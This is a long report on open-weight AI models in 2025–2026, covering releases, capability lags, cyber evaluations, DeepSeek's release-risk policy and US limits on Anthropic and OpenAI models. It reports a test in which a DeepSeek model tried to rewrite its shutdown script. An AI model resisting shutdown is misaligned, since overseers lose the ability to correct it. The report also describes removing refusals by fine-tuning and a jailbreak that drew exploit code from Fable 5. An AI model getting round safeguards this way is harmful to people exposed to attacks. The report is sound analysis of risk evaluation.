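DeepSeek released much more. It let the public download R1, which has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion of them for each token, along with an experimental version called R1-Zero and six smaller models. It also published a paper explaining its method, but kept the training data and code private. DeepSeek chose the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell the work as long as they keep the copyright notice. Unlike Meta's licence, it has no limit on the number of users and no list of forbidden purposes.

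The paper, which described how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, mattered as much as the weights. DeepSeek gave an ordinary language model problems in areas such as mathematics and programming, where software could check the answers. The model produced several answers to each problem, and DeepSeek rewarded correct answers in the right format, then adjusted the weights to make the better answers in each group more likely. DeepSeek didn't show the model any worked solutions. The model's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

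R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. To address this in R1, DeepSeek began with a few thousand readable examples, then applied the same kind of training it had used for R1-Zero, and added further rounds to improve the model's writing and general usefulness. It made the six smaller models by training existing Qwen and Llama models, from Alibaba and Meta, on about 800,000 examples that R1 had helped produce. Developers with modest computers could run these models and get some of R1's ability.

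DeepSeek compared R1 with a version of o1 that OpenAI had released the month before. R1 scored 79.8% on the mathematics competition, against 79.2% for o1, and 49.2% against 48.9% on a test of fixing real software bugs. o1 scored higher on graduate-level science questions, with 75.7% against 71.5% for R1. *Open-weight models*, by the research institute Epoch AI, described R1 as a rival to o1 at one-thirtieth of the cost.

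Outsiders had taken almost two years to publish a model as large as GPT-3, but DeepSeek released R1 four months after o1-preview, although US export controls barred the Chinese company from buying the best processors. Many people had assumed that a new method would give its inventor a longer lead. Investors also began to doubt how much hardware AI companies would need, and on 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss of any company up to then. Part of this reaction came from a misunderstanding of R1's widely quoted training cost of less than $6 million. That figure covered only the final training run of V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1, and left out research, failed experiments and the purchase of the processors.

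R1's practical effect is less certain. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, and that open models could not do much of the coding that earned Anthropic its revenue until mid-2026. The first claim probably goes too far, since many companies offered R1 to customers within weeks. But R1 changed what people expected from open models sooner than it changed how businesses worked.

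### OpenAI returns to open weights

Eleven days after R1 appeared, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on Reddit that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source and needed a different strategy. He added that not all of his colleagues agreed and that changing the strategy was not the company's highest priority. At the end of March he announced that OpenAI would publish an open-weight model within months. In July he postponed the release for more safety tests, because OpenAI could not withdraw the weights once they were published.

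On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b under the Apache 2.0 licence, which is about as permissive as the MIT licence and also covers patents. The larger model could run on a single data-centre processor and the smaller one on a good laptop. Two days later OpenAI released GPT-5, which it kept closed. Epoch AI's index scores gpt-oss-120b at 140.8 and GPT-5 at 150.0. Several small closed models score close to gpt-oss-120b, such as o3-mini from January 2025 at 141.6, though Epoch's estimate for gpt-oss-120b has a wide margin of error.

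Before the release, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous the larger model could become if someone modified it to cause harm. It removed the model's refusals, which developers usually leave in place during testing, and trained the model further, as an abuser could. OpenAI called this malicious fine-tuning. It trained one version, with access to web browsing, to be as capable as possible on biological tasks relevant to creating threats, and another to solve hacking challenges.

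Even after this training, the models generally did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged below its threshold for high risk in both fields, though the difference was sometimes small. Zhang reports that gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot performed about as well, and the best models overall came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI concluded that publishing gpt-oss might slightly improve what open models could do in biology but would not substantially advance it.

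This was a better test than OpenAI had run for GPT-2, because it measured what a determined and well-equipped abuser might achieve. But as in 2019, OpenAI argued partly from marginal risk. This time other companies had raised the baseline by publishing similar models, some with far less testing.

### Kimi K3 and the open models of late 2026

By then Chinese companies were publishing most of the strongest open models. DeepSeek reported that a December 2025 version of V3.2 matched Google's Gemini 3 Pro on many reasoning tests. A month later, according to Zhang, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 set records for searching and browsing the web.

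Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Within hours it led the coding ranking of Arena, a site where people compare the output of different models. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported that no Chinese model had done so before. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*, Moonshot acknowledged that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, though it beat the other models in the company's tests. Clark suspected that Moonshot had tuned K3 to do well on benchmarks at some expense to its wider abilities.

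Moonshot had so many customers that it stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after the launch, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. It published the weights on 27 July, as promised, so other companies could serve the customers Moonshot didn't have enough computers for. That same day, seven providers on one marketplace were offering the model, mostly at Moonshot's own price, according to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026).

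Moonshot's licence limits the business it can lose in this way. A company that sells access to AI models must sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates earn more than $20 million in any twelve months. Kimi K2's licence, a year earlier, only required very large products to display the model's name. K3 is much stronger than R1 but comes with more conditions, so licences have not become steadily freer as open models have improved. Both of Moonshot's conditions protect its business, and neither deals with dangerous uses.

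Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, thought K3 challenged a basic assumption of AI policy. Most proposals rely on a few companies that can check who their customers are and block dangerous requests, and publishing the weights of such a strong model removes that control.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro replaced K3 as the strongest open model within four months. Moonshot opened hosted access to it in October and published the weights twelve days later, on 4 November. Its hosted price was a third lower than K3's, and the licence kept the $20 million threshold, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. On 1 December Amazon published the weights of Ergo, which became the strongest open model from an American company.

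### How far behind the best closed models?

The open-weight lag is the time the best open models take to match the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured it with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that scores models from different years on one scale. He counted the time from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as well as an open model to the day the developer published the open model's weights.

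| Open model | Weights published | Closed model it had caught up with | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | GPT-4o | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | o1-preview | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 1 December 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 175 days |

Raschka names the closed models in the last two rows. In the other rows, the model shown is the one OpenAI released that many days earlier. The lag also grows between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind by 3 December, when it was still the best open model. These figures leave out models that companies keep for internal use, so the lag behind the strongest existing models is probably longer.

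In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the most capable open models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January, up from its October 2025 estimate of three months. Individual models can differ a lot from the average. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch's index when it came out on 20 April 2026, which was below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier.

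A short lag can still mean a large difference in ability. Epoch's four-month lag corresponded to 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026 GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on a different index and matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5, the best closed model that month, scored 60. When a much better closed model comes out, the difference in ability grows at once, but the measured lag grows only as time passes without an open model catching up.

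Most of these scores come from public benchmarks, and open models seem to do better on those than on private ones. *How far behind are open models?* (2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, measured the number of months between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model doing the same on each of 17 benchmarks. The lag was four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, probably because some developers train, intentionally or not, on the public questions or very similar ones.

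The difference between public and private tests may be smaller than it looks. To keep their questions secret, people who run private tests often use Chinese models through other companies' servers, where faults can lower the scores. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems in one of the private mathematics tests. Both would make open models look further behind than they are. The analysis, finished before Kimi K3 came out, found that the lag had been shortest around the release of R1 and had grown since, but K3.1 Pro's 64 days suggest that the trend has reversed.

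### Why the lag in hacking is different

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far open models trail the best closed models in cyber ability, which mostly means finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. AISI cares about this lag because it gives defenders time to repair their systems using the best closed models before anyone can download a model with the same abilities and no safeguards. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

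AISI tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks on company networks. Some of the short tasks were easy enough for a data analyst, while others required a decade of security experience. On these, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. The main simulated attack had 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI trusts the network results less because it has fewer such tests, and because a model may get stuck if it can't plan for that long, even if it has the necessary hacking skills.

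The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 more broadly. CAISI (2026) found that the model matched GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in cyber ability. It was therefore about six months behind the frontier overall and four months behind in cyber ability.

Kimi K3 showed the reverse pattern. It was 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure, but the two institutes found it far behind in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of a simulated network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and between steps 28 and 29 for the best American models. In a test of 41 weaknesses in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of the program, while the best closed models did so in 20 cases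 on average. K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, so it can sometimes break into a small, poorly defended network without human help.

One reason for the difference is that ability doesn't grow evenly across fields. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. GLM-5.2 had caught up with a model from before those jumps. AISI warned that its result did not predict how soon open models would match the newer ones. Open models might therefore take four months to match one closed model and much longer to match the next.

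Developers also choose what to train their models on. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the published version solved 81% of the problems in one of the company's internal hacking tests, compared with 90.5% for an unrestricted version. K3.1 Pro's results also varied widely between other fields. In Moonshot's published comparison, reproduced in IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, it scored 65.7% on a test of command-line tasks, almost level with Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. On a similar test with scientific tasks, it scored 38.1%, against 63.3% for Opus 5.5.

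Distillation, or training a model on the output of a stronger one, as Stanford did with Alpaca, may also play a part. It could pass on skill at common tasks better than skill at rare and difficult ones. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* suggests this may explain K3's weakness in both hacking and mathematics, but the test scores alone can't confirm it.

Different methods can also give different estimates of the lag for the same model in the same field. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch's cyber index to place GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released in August, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, to which CAISI belongs, estimated about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled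 tests, researchers say*. A difference of two or three months between two organisations' figures is therefore weak evidence that the lag has changed. AISI's comparison between 2025 and 2026 is more informative because AISI tested the older and newer models in similar ways.

All these cyber figures compare the models' full abilities, which can exceed what the public can get them to do. The British and American testers switched off the closed models' safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. Someone planning a crime may therefore find an open model that is several months behind more useful than a better closed model that refuses to help.

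However, someone who wants to run a model privately on a single machine is further behind than the usual estimates of the lag suggest, because hardware limits which models they can run. The Kimi K3 weights take up 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, lists a setup with at least 64 specialised processors for running the model. When Mozilla estimated the lag at 4.4 months in September 2026, it also found that the best open model that fitted on one server scored about 10 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fitted on one processor about 23 points below, as Tom's Hardware reported in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

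## Why have publishers of open weights begun to hold models back?

Three of the companies that made strong models free to download have since withheld one or reserved the right to. Meta kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026 and published its weights in October. Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models, offered the strongest Qwen 3.6 model only through its API, then published the weights of the top Qwen 3.8 model. DeepSeek has not named any model it will withhold, but in December 2026 it set out the conditions under which it would withhold one. Meta gave both commercial and safety reasons for being more selective, while DeepSeek's policy deals only with safety.

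### What Meta promised and what it opened

Meta never promised to publish everything. In April 2024, Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would stop publishing weights if a model's abilities changed so much that releasing it would be irresponsible. He sounded much more confident in his letter in favour of open source three months later, and many developers read the letter as a lasting commitment.

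Zuckerberg became more cautious in July 2025. In a public note about "superintelligence", AI that far exceeds human ability, he wrote that the technology would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. He told investors the same day that Meta had always kept some models private and expected to keep sharing leading ones. But he added that some models were becoming too large for most people to use, and that publishing those might mainly help competitors.

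By then Meta already had a model of this kind, Llama 4 Behemoth, with nearly two trillion parameters. Meta had previewed it in April 2025 but published only the two smaller Llama 4 models.

In April 2026, Meta kept Muse Spark closed and spoke only of opening future versions. In August it opened the small Muse Glimmer models, which gave the public some of Muse Spark's abilities. It went further than it had said in April when it released the weights of Muse Spark itself in October.

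The October release helps in weighing Meta's three reasons. Size explains little, because the open version is not much larger than DeepSeek-R1. Competition fits the timing better, since publishing Muse Spark in April would have given rivals Meta's newest work. Meta was also starting to offer partners access through an API, which weakened Zuckerberg's 2024 case for giving models away. By October the model was older, and Meta had less to protect.

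Safety could also explain the delay, but only if the concern was marginal risk, the danger a release adds to that of models already available. If Muse Spark had been too dangerous to publish in April regardless of other models, it would probably still have been too dangerous in October. But by then anyone could download Kimi K3, which remained the strongest open model until November. A rival's open model lowers both the added danger of publishing and the commercial value of keeping the weights private, so the dates alone can't show which of the two explains the delay.

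### Alibaba's two changes of course

Alibaba has alternated between publishing and withholding its top models more than Meta has. It published the weights of its largest Qwen3 model in April 2025. That September it introduced a bigger model, Qwen3-Max, but offered it only through its own services. It likewise kept the best Qwen 3.6 model behind its API, then published the weights of its top model again with Qwen 3.8.

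Alibaba can make money from both closed and open models, which may be why it changes course so easily. A closed model brings customers to its servers, but an open one spreads further, and many of the businesses that adopt it will still want to rent computers to run it. A company in this position can decide again with each version, so outsiders can infer little from any single decision. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) appeared on 4 December 2026 alongside the news that Alibaba had released the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B, which by Qwen's naming system has 35 billion parameters and uses 3 billion at a time. Developers nearly always publish their small models, so this release is weak evidence of what Alibaba will do with the largest Qwen4.

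Alibaba and Tencent, another large Chinese technology company, have also released advanced models with weakened abilities for attacking computer systems, according to Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*. Moonshot similarly left cybersecurity data out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. These companies still publish weights, so the release norm survives, but the weights are no longer those of the most capable model each company could have built.

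### What DeepSeek had said before

Of the three, DeepSeek had made the firmest promise to stay open. In a document on its website about how its models work, it describes itself as a research team that keeps to an open-source approach. In July 2026 its founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that this principle was unshakeable and covered even the strongest models. He reportedly saw no advantage in closed models and asked what good keeping its model closed had done ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. These remarks come from retellings of a private meeting, so the exact wording is uncertain. Argumenty i Fakty called them the direct opposite of the December policy.

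That is too strong, because Liang's remarks about ByteDance were about business, and nothing in the policy suggests that DeepSeek now expects to gain commercially from closing a model. He may still believe those remarks. But the policy does contradict the word "even" in his promise, because the strongest models are the ones DeepSeek may now withhold.

DeepSeek had said much less about safety. It released V3.2 in December 2025 without publishing any safety tests. Transformer wrote that the company might have run some and kept the results to itself, and that V3.2 was probably not capable enough to be dangerous anyway. Three months earlier, South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’* had given the first point some support, citing a person familiar with the matter who said that DeepSeek had tested its models internally for such risks. The newspaper added that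 Chinese companies, unlike American ones, did not announce their findings.

DeepSeek was not unusual in this. Actualno reports that in October 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models that nine leading Chinese AI companies had released in recent years. Only 3.6% of them, about 31, came with published safety test results.

DeepSeek then hired Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, to evaluate DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813. Concordia published its assessment on 25 November 2026. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that, in one test, the model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40% of runs without the filters that a hosting company adds, and in 12% with them. The higher figure is the relevant one for downloaded weights, which don't include those filters. DeepSeek published its policy eight days after the assessment.

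### The three levels

The policy is a 12-page summary that DeepSeek posted on its website on the evening of 3 December. It covers four kinds of risk:

- cyberattacks, especially large-scale ones
- chemical and biological weapons, where a model might make any step from design to use easier
- harmful manipulation, which means persuading or deceiving large numbers of people or a few very influential ones
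- loss of control, including a model that copies or improves itself without permission

For each risk, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards can reduce the danger to an acceptable level. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, illustrates the second question by distinguishing a model that can deceive people but has no tendency to do so from one that does it readily. This difference matters less once the weights are public, because someone who retrains a model can change its tendencies much more easily than give it a new ability.

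DeepSeek then assigns the model a level in each of the four areas by comparing it with the strongest open model and the leading closed models available through an API.

| Level | Ability in the risk area | To offer it as a hosted service | To publish the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open model | Routine assessment | Routine assessment |
| L2 | At or above the best open model, but short of the leading closed ones | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards and explicit approval | The same, and DeepSeek must consider a staged release |
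| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Red-line analysis | Red-line analysis must show a documented safety margin |

DeepSeek's red lines are levels of danger that it treats as unacceptable. It takes all five, which span the four areas, from a framework that Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. According to Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), each red line combines the setting where the model runs, the source of the threat and the abilities that would make the harm possible. The same hacking skill could therefore be acceptable in one setting and not in another. Published weights can end up in any setting, so a red-line analysis for an open release has to assume that the model will run in some dangerous ones.

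DeepSeek must test every model that it might publish, whatever its level, with the service's filters switched off. This requirement is sensible but fairly modest, since the model's own refusals stay in place. OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss gave a better idea of what a skilled abuser could achieve.

At L2, DeepSeek must also prefer safeguards that still work after release, such as removing dangerous material from the training data. The company only has to consider a staged release. Zhidongxi's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026), the fullest account of the document, lists this requirement alongside the filter-free tests, which DeepSeek must complete.

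According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), DeepSeek will not release a model if it finds the remaining risk unacceptable. It can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability.

### A weaker model with one dangerous strength

DeepSeek sets the levels separately for each risk because overall rankings can hide a dangerous strength. Suppose it trains a programming model that scores below the best open model on general benchmarks. A rule based on overall ability would let DeepSeek publish the model after routine checks. The invented scores below show how DeepSeek's policy would treat it.

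| Risk area | New model | Best open model | Best closed model | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 84 | 70 | 82 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological | 55 | 60 | 75 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 48 | 52 | 66 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 61 | 58 | 73 | L2 |

The cyber score blocks publication, since a single L3 result is enough to do so. The L2 result for loss of control would require a separate red-line analysis and approval from DeepSeek's ethics committee.

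To assess the cyber risk, DeepSeek would have to ask what criminals or hostile states could do with the model on their own machines, without filters or monitoring. It might conclude that the model finds many weaknesses in software but rarely completes an attack on a well-defended network, leaving a comfortable margin below the red line. It could then record that margin and publish the weights. If it found no such margin, it could still offer the model through its website and API, provided it concluded that this form of access would not cross the red line.

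DeepSeek could also weaken the model's hacking ability and test it again. If the cyber score dropped from 84 to 75, the model would fall to L2. At 65 it would be L1 for cyber, but the loss-of-control result would still keep it from a routine release. Moonshot's experience suggests that a developer can weaken this ability, but only partly, since the published Kimi K3.1 Pro still solved most of the problems in the company's hacking test.

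Real models have uneven abilities too, though the best-known recent example is uneven in the opposite direction. Kimi K3 was close to the frontier overall but far behind it in hacking, so a rule based on overall ability would have been stricter with it than DeepSeek's rule.

### Thresholds that move

The levels compare a model with its competitors, so a model's level can fall even though its capabilities haven't changed. The programming model, for example, is at L3 for cyberattacks on the day DeepSeek finishes it. Two months later a closed developer releases a model that is better at hacking, and the programming model drops to L2. When another company publishes stronger weights, it drops to L1, and DeepSeek then needs only a routine assessment in that area.

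This makes sense as a judgement of marginal risk, but it has the same weakness as OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, in which each release raised the baseline for the next. Competitors' releases can also raise DeepSeek's baseline. If a rival with looser rules published first, DeepSeek could follow under routine procedures, even if the rival should never have released its model.

DeepSeek seems to have seen part of this problem. According to Zhidongxi, its assessors must record the severity, the likelihood, the uncertainty and its sources, the marginal contribution and the cumulative contribution for each harm. Recording the cumulative contribution could reveal a series of small steps that add up to a large one. The red lines could too, since they describe harms and don't rise when competitors improve. But the red-line analysis starts only at L2, so a model below the best open one can avoid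 it.

For now, the policy will affect DeepSeek most when one of its models becomes the best open model in any of the four areas, because such a model is at L2 or above by definition. If DeepSeek stays behind Moonshot and the others in all four areas, it can go on publishing much as before.

### Who judges the margin

The policy does not close any model, as Exame points out, and DeepSeek could use it for years without refusing a release. DeepSeek says it still follows an open-weight path, and that the usual question is how and on what conditions to release a model, rather than whether to release it.

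DeepSeek also judges its own safety margin, which is the distance between the risk that remains after safeguards and the red line. The policy gives no number for how large this margin must be. According to Actualno, the company says its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and on an international discussion that is still taking shape. That is a fair description of the science, since nobody can reliably measure how close a model is to enabling a biological attack. Two careful assessors could therefore disagree about whether the same test results show a margin.

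Ordinarily, only people who work for DeepSeek decide whether to release a model. The ethics committee that approves releases has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It may invite outside experts. ChinaTechNews reports that the teams that evaluate models must be independent of those that manage releases, which should make it harder for a product manager to pressure a tester. But the committee itself includes both managers and product staff. 刘 doubts that companies will keep such safety promises when they conflict with business interests.

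Outsiders will get some information from the model card, a short document about a model's design and limits that DeepSeek must publish with each new model. In it, DeepSeek must confirm that it assessed the model under the policy, name the risks it covered, summarise the results, including any from outside evaluators, and explain the decision to publish. This would be a clear change from V3.2, and anyone will be able to check at the next release whether DeepSeek has done it. But the company has not committed to publishing the full analysis behind a safety margin, so readers might learn that it found a margin for an L3 model without learning how.

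The policy gives DeepSeek little control after publication. The company will watch for reports of problems and take complaints, and its licence and terms of use are supposed to cover the harms in the policy. Yet ChinaTechNews expects DeepSeek to keep the MIT licence, which doesn't forbid any use. Separate terms might forbid harmful uses, but the alleged military use of Llama suggests that such terms do little to stop someone who already has the weights.

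DeepSeek plans to review the policy at least once a year, according to Bnews' *DeepSeek công bố chính sách quản lý rủi ro AI*, and can presumably loosen or tighten it. It may also have to adapt to the Chinese government. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government has encouraged open models while insisting on control, and that by August it had not settled how to balance the two. The status of the policy's text is also a little unclear, because on 4 December, the day after it appeared, Guancha noticed that it was gone from DeepSeek's transparency page and had to work from a copy that users had saved.

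## Is limited access to the strongest closed models a return to staged release?

Companies that keep their best models on their own servers also narrowed access in 2026. In April, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. In June, the US government restricted Anthropic's next models and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. In October, Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon to selected users. These launches resemble that of GPT-2, which OpenAI also released in steps because it feared misuse.

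### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Within a few weeks, the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

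Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to eleven large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. The aim was for them to repair their own systems before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, and on 2 June it invited about 150 more organisations. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Each flaw remains until someone writes a patch and users install it.

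Like OpenAI in 2019, Anthropic expected other developers to catch up and wanted to use the time before they did. But it was more specific about the condition for wider release. It would offer models of this class widely once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous output. It planned to try those safeguards first on a new, less dangerous Claude Opus model.

### Was the jump in hacking ability real?

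Some people suspected Anthropic of exaggerating. They pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and had launched without leading to a catastrophe. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence and distinguished finding a flaw from turning a known flaw into a working attack, two skills that the argument had mixed together.

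Anthropic was right about the second skill. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The two models had looked equal partly because some testers had used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and partly because several older benchmarks were too easy to separate them. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

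The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was paying for much of the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited software library, had already checked their code with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms.

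The model's skill at exploiting flaws is a better argument for limiting access than the flaws it found, which Anthropic's announcement emphasized. Defenders can search for flaws with many tools, but a model that reliably builds attacks gives them less time to install patches. Epoch concluded that if many people had access to this skill, patching would probably have to be much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks.

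### Fable 5 and the blocked abilities

On 9 June, 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic launched a stronger model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5, which had some safeguards removed, went to Glasswing partners, while Claude Fable 5 was released to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that both versions used the same underlying model.

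The difference lay mainly in the classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers. When a user asked Fable 5 for certain kinds of help with hacking, biology or chemistry, the classifiers sent the request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. They did the same with some attempts at distillation. Anthropic set them to catch many harmless requests too, so a dangerous one would have to look very innocent to get through. Fortune (2026) reported early data showing that at least 95% of sessions still ran entirely on Fable 5.

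OpenAI could hold back only whole GPT-2 models, because anyone who downloaded one got everything it could do. Anthropic could give the public most of a model's abilities and keep the rest for approved users, but only because the model ran on servers where its classifiers could intervene.

Before the launch, the US government, the AI Security Institute and several private organisations worked with Anthropic for thousands of hours to try to break Fable 5's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic warned that narrower jailbreaks were probably unavoidable.

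### The order of 12 June

One such jailbreak led the government to intervene three days later. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws, and it wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, as it announced that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It explained on 30 June, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

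Anthropic said other public models could find the same flaws without any jailbreak. In the later post, it named some of them, including GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and reported that every model it had tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same attack code. If so, the jailbreak added almost nothing to what people could already do. The government did not publish its own assessment, so outsiders have to rely mainly on Anthropic's account. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

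The department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

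Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department had often used such letters to restrict semiconductor sales to China. But those letters normally named particular buyers, and this one covered every foreigner in the world. The department also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not one. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. Mayer Brown did think that the publicly documented hacking ability gave the worry about foreign intelligence services some factual basis. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order cancelled.

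The department first relaxed the order on 26 June, when it exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and certain trusted partners from the rule on Mythos 5. On 30 June it sent Anthropic a letter, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), saying that a licence was "no longer required" for either model. With that wording, the department did not concede that it had lacked the authority to require one. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

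Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted ordinary programming work more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to important new models, staff to help with testing, and quick reports of serious jailbreaks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the two sides had worked to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). Another developer could not learn from either explanation what result would be good enough.

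### GPT-5.6 and approval by request

The government's approach to OpenAI was less formal. The White House cybersecurity and science policy offices asked the company to give GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the reason was "Mythos-like" capability.

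OpenAI agreed, and began a limited preview with 20 partners on 26 June. Sam Altman told staff in a memo, quoted by Quartz (2026), that the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* described the arrangement more mildly, saying the company had told the government which partners were taking part. It also said that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems.

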